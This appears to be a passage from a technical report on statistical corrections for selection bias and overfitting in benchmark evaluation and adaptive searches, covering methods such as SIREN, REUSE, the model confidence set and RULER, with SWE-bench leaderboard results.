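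For searches over trading rules, Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, suggests running the entire search on artificial market data that contain nothing to predict, and rejecting the search method if it still finds significant results. Nikolopoulos suggests this because the SPA test relies on knowing the number of candidates, which in an adaptive search may be "implicit, effectively infinite". The check requires many complete searches. It is also harder to apply to a benchmark, because the developer would need realistic items on which no candidate could truly beat the comparison system.

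### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Organisers of machine learning competitions faced this problem because contestants could submit many models to a leaderboard that scored them all on the same hidden data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed an algorithm that reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of 1 point and a previous best of 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% gets the reply 70%, and one that scores 71.4% gets 71%. A contestant can receive only about 100 different replies, however many models they submit, so later models have far fewer ways to adapt to the data.

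With k submissions and n items, the Ladder's error in tracking the best model is at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3), apart from small terms. When Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard that released every score, it quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder had only a small bias under the same attack. But the guarantee is too weak to help on a small benchmark. For 500 items, 100 submissions and a step of 5 points, their formula limits the error only to about 50 points. The Ladder also gives no score for a model that doesn't improve on the best so far, so its output can't be used for the SPA test.

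The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the same year, is more general. The analyst explores a training set freely and checks each finding through an algorithm that also has access to a hidden holdout set. If the two sets roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training result, which reveals very little about the holdout set. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The analyst gets less exact answers and has to replace the holdout set after too many disagreements. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) presents adaptive analysis as a major reason for false findings in machine learning and throughout the sciences.

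### What studies of repeated test-set use found

Overfitting to a test set means making gains on its particular items that don't carry over to new ones. In practice, researchers have found much less of it than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could see a public ranking throughout, but the final ranking came from data used only once. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in the Kaggle competition they examined.

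Hardt and Recht discuss studies that recreated the test sets of two image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original procedures. Every model scored lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the drop was smaller for the best models. If repeated use of the old test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most time to learn from it. Slight differences between the new and old images are a more likely cause.

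Hardt and Recht give two reasons why overfitting was mild. Different models tend to get the same items right, so many submissions are less distinct than they appear. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements on the previous best, which has a similar effect to the Ladder. The size of the test sets probably helped as well. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of only 0.3 points, which leaves little room for chance to raise the best score.

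Automated searches often use fewer items and run for many more rounds, which makes overfitting more likely. In each of 200 rounds, Sun and colleagues had a Qwen model propose up to eight changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. Even with test sets of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted using some existing methods were not real improvements. The older evidence is reassuring for large test sets that people use occasionally, but much less so for an agent that tries hundreds of changes on a few hundred items.

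### SIREN

SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, estimates performance after an adaptive search has ended. It works as follows:

1. End the search and freeze a shortlist. In the main experiments, the search used 100 items. The shortlist had 10 candidates after a random search and 6 after a search with DSPy, a program that optimizes prompts.
2. Take a separate pool of items and split it at random into two halves. Do this ten times.
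3. In each split, use the scores on the first half to give every candidate a weight proportional to exp(score/τ). The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half, and average the results of the ten splits.

Step 3 is a soft selection. A hard selection would choose the candidate with the highest score on the first half, so when two candidates are almost tied, a few items could change which one is chosen. The usual formulas don't account for this variation. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals for hard selection contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With soft selection, they contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

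SIREN calculates its intervals with a multiplier bootstrap. It works out how much each item contributes to the final estimate, either through the weights when the item is in the first half or directly through the scores when it is in the second. It then subtracts the average contribution, multiplies each item's remainder by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the products. The spread of 2,000 such sums, suitably scaled, shows how much the estimate would vary with other items. Each item gets the same random multiplier for every system, which preserves the correlations between systems, as drawing whole rows does in the SPA test. In one example, using this method instead of redrawing the items and repeating all the splits cut the time from 281 milliseconds to 7.5.

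Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, with four search budgets. They compared SIREN with the common practice of reporting the highest score on the pool. The table shows the average difference from the study's reference value, in percentage points.

| Subject and search method | Highest score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
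| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value follows SIREN's own selection rule, averaged over 100,000 random splits. In these experiments, that rule weighted candidates almost equally instead of picking the best one. With τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, a candidate with 40% accuracy got only 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. The reference value is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, and the highest score exceeds it partly because the best prompt really is better than average. For 10 equally good candidates with about 30% accuracy, luck would add only about 2 points on the 1,251 mathematics items, even if their errors were independent, so it can't explain the whole 3.06 points.

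Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target and found an average error of 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. But they treated the candidates' scores on the whole pool as their true scores, so the comparison can't detect luck in those scores and probably makes the highest score look more accurate than it is.

Simulations with known true scores are clearer evidence. With 500 items and equally good candidates, the highest score exceeded the true score by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and 4.0 points with 50. SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points. In the same simulations, a system with 50 candidates outscored an equally good one with 3 candidates 94% of the time.

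SIREN's intervals apply to one completed search and its frozen shortlist, so they don't measure how well the same search method would do if someone ran it again. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure this by repeating a search on five sets of development items. They estimated that the soft rule from one search scored 0.47 points below the average candidate returned by the repeated searches, but the 95% interval, from −2.98 to 1.89 points, was too wide to show which scored higher. A developer who plans to release a single configuration would learn more from testing it on fresh items.

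### Tests for searches that continue

An agent that keeps modifying itself has to decide after every round whether to accept a change. Creating a fresh set of items for each decision would be expensive, so Sun and colleagues designed REUSE, a method that uses the same evaluation set for every decision. The agent develops its changes on other data and learns only which changes were accepted, not their scores on the evaluation set or the items they failed.

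Later candidates can then depend on the evaluation items only through the record of past decisions, and the possible records can be counted. With K candidates per round and p acceptances in the first t − 1 rounds, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ of them, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. Each possible record leads to candidates that are fixed without reference to the evaluation items, so a Bonferroni correction over all the records is valid. In round t, each candidate's share of the total error rate α is

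δ = α / [t(t + 1) (p + 1)(p + 2) C(t − 1, p) Kᵖ⁺¹].

A candidate has to pass the exact coin-toss test against the current system at a threshold equal to a fixed fraction of δ. The procedure uses the rest of δ for a lower limit on the total improvement so far.

The threshold soon becomes very strict. Suppose α is 0.05, each round has eight candidates, half of δ goes to the test, and a candidate and the current system disagree on 80 of 500 items. In the first round, the candidate must win at least 55 of the 80. In round 100, after five acceptances, it must win at least 78. With 10,000 items and the same rate of disagreement, Sun and colleagues' formula gives a detectable improvement of about 1.5 points in the first round and 3.9 points in round 100. REUSE is therefore practical only with large evaluation sets or when the changes affect few items.

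In the forest experiment, REUSE accepted no false improvements, and the final programs' true accuracy was within 0.04 points of that of the best competing methods. The experiment used a conventional prediction task with plenty of data, so it doesn't show how well REUSE would work for language models tested on a few hundred questions.

Other proposals test each candidate on a stream of new items, using anytime-valid tests, whose error rate holds however often the analyst checks the results and whenever the test stops. *PACE* uses such tests to decide which changes a self-modifying agent should keep.

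These tests work like a series of bets. Suppose an analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets 22.5% of the current amount on the candidate each time it and the comparison system disagree on a new item. A win multiplies the money by 1.225, and a loss multiplies it by 0.775. If the candidate is no better than the comparison system, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every item and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the money reaches 20 units. If the candidate wins 49 of every 80 disagreements, as in the worked example, reaching 20 units takes about 730 items.

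*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to an agent that keeps inventing trading rules. Each new rule gets a share of a fixed lifetime error rate and can use only data that arrive after it is registered. Abandoning a rule doesn't free its share, and a modified rule counts as a new one. If a benchmark candidate got a twentieth of a 5% error rate, its money would have to reach 400 units, which would take about 1,500 new items in the same example.

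Benhamou and colleagues simulated 24 trading rules that had no real advantage. Repeated ordinary tests approved at least one rule in 94.5% of 3,000 simulations, while their method approved none. In a separate simulation, an agent used past results to choose which rules to register and when, and the method falsely approved a rule 1.77% of the time. When they gave a rule a real advantage, the method detected it 70.1% of the time, but detection took a median of 2,327 trading days, or about nine years.

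*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses related tests for auditors who choose what to examine as they go, so their sampling rule can't be specified in advance. Such methods suit leaderboards that keep receiving new votes or tasks. They don't make it safe to reuse a fixed benchmark, because items whose results were used to build a candidate aren't new evidence about that candidate. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to earlier error-control methods for self-improving systems, because those methods' guarantees require each candidate to be independent of the data used to evaluate it.

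## Finding which systems could be best and correcting the top score

A rejection by the SPA test means that at least one candidate beats the comparison system. The developer needs other methods to find out which candidates do, whether the top one could be the best of all, and how much of its score is luck. Most of these methods need only the item-by-candidate table that the SPA test already uses.

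### Which candidates beat the comparison system

Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published a stepwise form of White's Reality Check in 2005. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, describe it as an improvement because it identifies every alternative that significantly outperforms the comparison system. With studentized differences, it works as follows:

1. Calculate every candidate's studentized difference, and use the bootstrap to find the critical value for the largest of them.
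2. Name every candidate above the critical value as better than the comparison system.
3. Take the named candidates out and recalculate the critical value for the rest, using the same bootstrap samples.
4. Name any remaining candidate above the new critical value, and repeat until a round adds no names.

In the worked example, with 20 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the first critical value is 2.64 standard errors, or 4.7 points. Suppose 10 candidates exceed it. The critical value for the other 10 is then 2.45 standard errors, or 4.4 points, so a candidate leading by 4.5 points passes in the second round. If only one candidate had passed the first round, the critical value would barely have fallen. The later rounds are therefore most useful when many candidates are truly better.

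Even with repeated testing, the chance of naming any candidate wrongly, called the familywise error rate, is at most 5% over all rounds together in large samples. The first wrong name can only come in a round where all the candidates that are not truly better are still in the calculation. The critical value in that round is at least as high as one calculated for those candidates alone, and the luckiest of them exceeds that lower value at most 5% of the time.

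Romano and Wolf's test has the same weakness as the Reality Check, because it treats every candidate not yet named a winner as equal to the comparison system. It removes only winners, so clear failures stay in the calculation throughout. In 2010 Po-Hsuan Hsu, Yu-Chin Hsu and Chung-Ming Kuan published a stepwise SPA test, which applies Hansen's bound for poor candidates in every round. With the 80 added failures from the worked example, a candidate needs a lead of 5.4 points to pass the first round of Romano and Wolf's test, but only 4.7 points in the stepwise SPA test.

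The stepwise SPA test is better for a long search log with many failures. It identifies at least one candidate whenever the SPA test rejects at the same level, so running it afterwards never loses that rejection. Romano and Wolf's version is safer for a borderline result on a small benchmark, because it doesn't depend on sorting candidates into equals and poor ones.

The arch library includes both Romano and Wolf's stepwise test and the model confidence set, and it cites the papers on both in its *References*. Its stepwise test is built on its SPA test, so the developer has to scale the differences and set the block size as before.

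### The model confidence set

A leaderboard often has no natural comparison system, and its readers want to know which entries could be the best. A model confidence set is a group of systems that contains the best one with a chosen probability, much as a confidence interval contains a true score. If several systems tie for best, it contains all of them with that probability. The procedure starts with every system and removes the worst ones:

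1. Calculate how far each system's score falls below the average score of the set, and divide by the standard error of that gap. The largest result is the test statistic.
2. Redraw whole rows of the table many times. In each draw, centre every system's gap on zero and record the largest studentized gap.
3. If the test statistic is above the 95th percentile of the recorded values, reject the claim that all systems in the set are equally good. Remove the system that produced the statistic and return to step 1.
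4. Stop at the first test that doesn't reject. The systems still in the set are the model confidence set.

A test can show that systems are not all equal without showing which one is worse. Hansen and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem by always removing the system that led the test to reject equality.

With enough items, the procedure removes all the inferior systems before it removes any of the best ones. The next test then compares only equally good systems, so it rejects, and wrongly removes one of them, at most 5% of the time. If it doesn't reject, the procedure ends.

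Each system also gets a p value, the largest from any test up to and including the one that would remove it. In an example from Hansen and colleagues, the first three tests give p values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02. The third system's p value is 0.04, because the procedure can remove it only after removing the second. At a threshold of 0.03, the procedure would remove only the first system.

The set is large when the data are uninformative. Hansen and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a method that always picks one winner hides the uncertainty. In one simulation, they spaced 100 models evenly so that the worst trailed the best by five standard errors of a single model's average. With 250 observations, the 90% set kept an average of 60 models when errors were independent and 15 when the correlation between models was 0.95, because the correlation made the differences between models much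 less noisy. The set contained the best model in at least 97% of repetitions. When all 100 models were equally good, it contained all of them in 87% to 88% of repetitions, slightly less than the intended 90%.

The model confidence set procedure can also replace the SPA test, because if a designated comparison system falls outside the set, at least one other system is significantly better. Hansen and colleagues used the procedure to settle a dispute between two groups of economists over whether inflation models based on the Phillips curve could beat a forecast of no change. The group that concluded they could had based its no-change forecast on the last month's inflation, and that forecast was never in the set. The other group had used the past year's inflation, and its no-change forecast had the smallest error of all the forecasts in the later period.

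### Multiple comparisons with the best

An older and simpler approach, multiple comparisons with the best, checks every system in turn against all its rivals:

1. Pick a system and calculate each rival's lead over it.
2. Use the bootstrap to find how large the greatest of these leads would be by luck if all the systems were equally good, and take the 95th percentile as the limit.
3. Keep the system if no rival's lead exceeds the limit, and do the same for every other system.

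Suppose a leaderboard has 21 systems, and each pair disagrees on 16% of its 500 items. If the leads have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 4.7 points, as in the worked example, so any system within that limit of the leader could be the best.

The truly best system drops out only if some rival leads it by a margin that luck alone would produce at most 5% of the time. The set therefore contains it with at least 95% probability, without further correction for the number of systems. If several systems tie for best, this guarantee applies to each one separately, while the model confidence set covers them all together. Hansen and colleagues point out that a series of SPA tests could also cover them all, but each test would need a stricter threshold and the procedure would lose substantial power.

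Multiple comparisons with the best is easy to explain and suits a leaderboard of fairly similar systems. The model confidence set is better when many entries are clearly poor, because it removes them and recalculates the threshold.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 workshop study, applied multiple comparisons with the best to simulated data matched to six tasks on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. When the study redrew the benchmark's items, the listed winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time. The 95% sets of possible winners contained the best model at least 95% of the time but held 8 to 35 models. A simulation of Chatbot Arena's votes showed similar instability.

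The listed winners may still have been good models even if the rate is low. If 30 models are almost equally good, the best one rarely gets the top score, but a user who chooses another loses very little. The result therefore casts more doubt on claims that a model is the best than on decisions about which model to use.

The set also depends on whether the analyst resamples questions or whole subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings on MMLU vary substantially between subjects.

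### Inference on winners

None of these methods changes the top score itself. *Inference on Winners*, a 2024 paper by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, gives a way to correct it. The method uses the fact that the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score follows a normal curve with the part below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected score is the true score that would make the observed score the median of this truncated curve. The same reasoning gives a confidence interval.

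The correction depends heavily on the winner's lead over the runner-up. Suppose the winner scores 84% with a standard error of 2 points. If the runner-up scores 80%, the correction is less than 0.1 points. If it scores 83%, the correction is 2.1 points. But if it scores 83.8%, the correction is about 14 points, which lowers the winner's score to about 70%, because a system whose true score was 84% would usually win by more than 0.2 points. Andrews and colleagues also give a hybrid method that limits such large corrections.

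Inference on winners suits a developer who needs a confidence interval for the winner's true score and knows exactly how the winner was chosen. Xu and colleagues note that such methods need a separate derivation for each selection procedure.

### How RULER corrects a score

Xu and colleagues published their own method, RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), in November 2026. It estimates the overstatement by repeating the selection on resampled tasks. Let n be the number of tasks in the benchmark and m the smaller number drawn each time (not the number of candidates, as before). The estimate is

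The correction to the top score is √(m/n) times the average, over all draws, of the difference between two scores: the score of each draw's winner on the drawn tasks minus the same system's score on all n tasks.

For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the calculation goes like this:

1. Draw 268 tasks with replacement, keeping every system's result on each task. The number comes from rounding 500^0.9 down.
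2. Find the system with the highest score on the drawn tasks, and subtract its score on all 500.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences. The average is about 1.5 points.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500. This gives 1.12 points.

Repeating the calculation for the second-placed system in each draw gives a correction for second place, and so on down the leaderboard. Two systems tied for first on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2%. RULER subtracts the average of the corrections for their places from each tied system's score. That average is 0.90 points here, so both adjusted scores are 78.3%.

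RULER draws fewer tasks than the benchmark has because an ordinary bootstrap treats the observed gaps between systems as real. If two systems are equally good but one got lucky, the lucky one starts each draw with an advantage and wins too often, so the bootstrap underestimates the effect of luck. Smaller draws are noisier, so the original gap matters less. When the method draws m tasks from a benchmark of n, it detects on average about 1/√(1 + m/n) of the true overstatement for two equally good systems. This is 71% when m equals n, and 81% when m is 268 and n is 500.

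Very small draws have the opposite fault of hiding real gaps. Xu and colleagues simulated two systems on 500 tasks. When the true scores were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average. RULER reduced this error to 0.22 points with larger draws and 0.05 with draws of 41 tasks. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, there was almost nothing to correct, but RULER still subtracted 0.18 points with the larger draws and 0.82 with the smaller ones.

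### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested RULER on real data by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, 200 times. They used one half to rank the systems and calculate the correction, and the other to rescore the same systems. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after, a reduction of 69%. For second to fifth place, the reductions ranged from 47% to 55%.

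These errors are larger than those on a full benchmark, since halving the number of tasks makes the overstatement about 1.4 times as large. The correction's effect also varied between benchmarks. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the error fell only from 7.8 points to 3.2. On Tau2 Telecom and the combined LiveBench, the correction lowered the top score too far, leaving a larger error than before. Both had a clear leader, as in the simulation with a 10-point gap.

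In simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores are known, RULER cut the winner's average error from 1.41 to 0.21 points, while an ordinary bootstrap cut it to 0.46. RULER reduced the typical error in a single benchmark (root mean square) only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. It removes most of the upward bias, but the adjusted score is still an estimate from 500 tasks and needs an error bar.

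A developer can apply RULER to a search log or a public leaderboard if the candidates were fixed in advance. After an adaptive search, the developer needs fresh items or a method such as SIREN.

### Results on 14 benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Estimated overstatement | Entries in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.9 points | 19 |
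| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.1 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.2 | 5 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 1.9 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.5 | 9 |
| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 1.1 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Bash Only | 500 | 41 | 76.8% | 1.1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.9 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.9 | 4 |
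| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5% | 0.6 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.2 | 1 |
| LiveBench, combined | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 0.1 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.1 | 2 |

The two benchmarks with 50 tasks had the largest estimated overstatements, even though one of them had just seven entries. The data date from between August 2024 and April 2026, so many of the models are old.

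The tiers come from the same draws. For each entry, RULER finds a range of places that covers at least 80% of its results. It then goes down the leaderboard, adding entries to the top tier as long as all their ranges share at least one place. On SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the top three entries came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of draws, and 13 of the 173 entries were in the top tier.

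Xu and colleagues say that their ranges summarise the draws and don't jointly guarantee coverage, so the top tier is not a confidence set and has no fixed probability of containing the best system. Its size also depends on the settings. It grew to 29 entries with ranges covering 99% of results. It shrank to four when whole code repositories varied together, although the estimated overstatement hardly changed. A model confidence set or multiple comparisons with the best is more suitable for a claim with a stated error rate.

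RULER estimates that the February 2026 leaders' scores are overstated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in SWE-bench Verified's top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer who claims a new record should lead by more than the estimated overstatement. This is a useful warning, but it can't replace a test of the difference between the two scores. The previous record was probably overstated too, so subtracting it from the new one cancels some of the overstatement. A lead of more than 0.9 points can also easily be due to chance.

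Benchmark designers can use the estimate to choose how many tasks to include. If the entries are about equally good, the overstatement shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate from the SWE-bench Verified data that about 630 tasks would reduce it to 1 point, 2,500 to half a point and 63,000 to a tenth of a point.

### Where SWE-bench Verified stands now

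Scores on SWE-bench Verified have risen substantially since February 2026. In Vals AI's own runs, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on September 1 with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2% (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). First and second place were three tasks apart, which is too few to be significant even without a correction. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

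These scores are not directly comparable with the 79.2% from February, because Vals AI gives every model the same simple agent, while the leaderboard it came from mixed many kinds of systems. The official site's default view now also shows results from SWE-bench running every model in the same agent. Updates to an agent can also affect scores. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of its agent may not be comparable, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved significantly after a major upgrade to its own setup in February.

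The benchmark also has problems that correcting for luck can't fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. All the leading models it tested had also seen some of the tasks in training, since they could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem.

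About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A system that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Models may have become better at guessing what a flawed test requires, but another likely explanation is that they learned the solutions in training.

### Entries that are not on the list

RULER, the model confidence set and multiple comparisons with the best adjust only for choosing among the systems in the table. If an entry was the best of many private variants, its score was already too high when it reached the leaderboard.

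Choosing the best of several unreported variants can inflate a score by more than the correction removes. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. Suppose an entry with that score is the best of 27 equally good variants, the number Singh and colleagues found for Meta on Chatbot Arena, and the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.56. Its score would then be about 2.4 points too high on average before it was ranked against other entries. RULER's correction for the SWE-bench Verified leaders was 0.9 points. There is no evidence that those leaders came from such a search, but the leaderboard data couldn't rule it out.

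Xu and colleagues note that their method does not remove bias from selective reporting, submissions adapted to earlier results, or contamination. The adjusted score for a public leaderboard is therefore best read as correcting only for competition among the public entries.

### Choosing a method

All the guarantees in the table assume that the list of systems is complete and was fixed without using the test items. Most also require a large number of items.

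| Question | Method | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any candidate beat the comparison system? | SPA test | Item scores of all candidates and the comparison system | If none does, the test rejects at most 5% of the time |
| Which candidates beat it? | Stepwise SPA test, or Romano and Wolf's test for borderline results | The same | At most a 5% chance of naming even one candidate wrongly |
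| Which systems could be the best, when many are clearly poor or several may be tied? | Model confidence set | Item scores of all systems; no comparison system | The set contains all the best systems with at least 95% probability |
| Which systems could be the best, when most are similar? | Multiple comparisons with the best | The same | The set contains any one best system with at least 95% probability |
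| How much is the top score overstated on average? | RULER | The same | The average error becomes small relative to the standard error as the number of items grows; no error bar |
| What range of true scores is plausible for the winner? | Inference on winners | All scores, with their standard errors and correlations | The interval contains the winner's true score with 95% probability, allowing for the selection |
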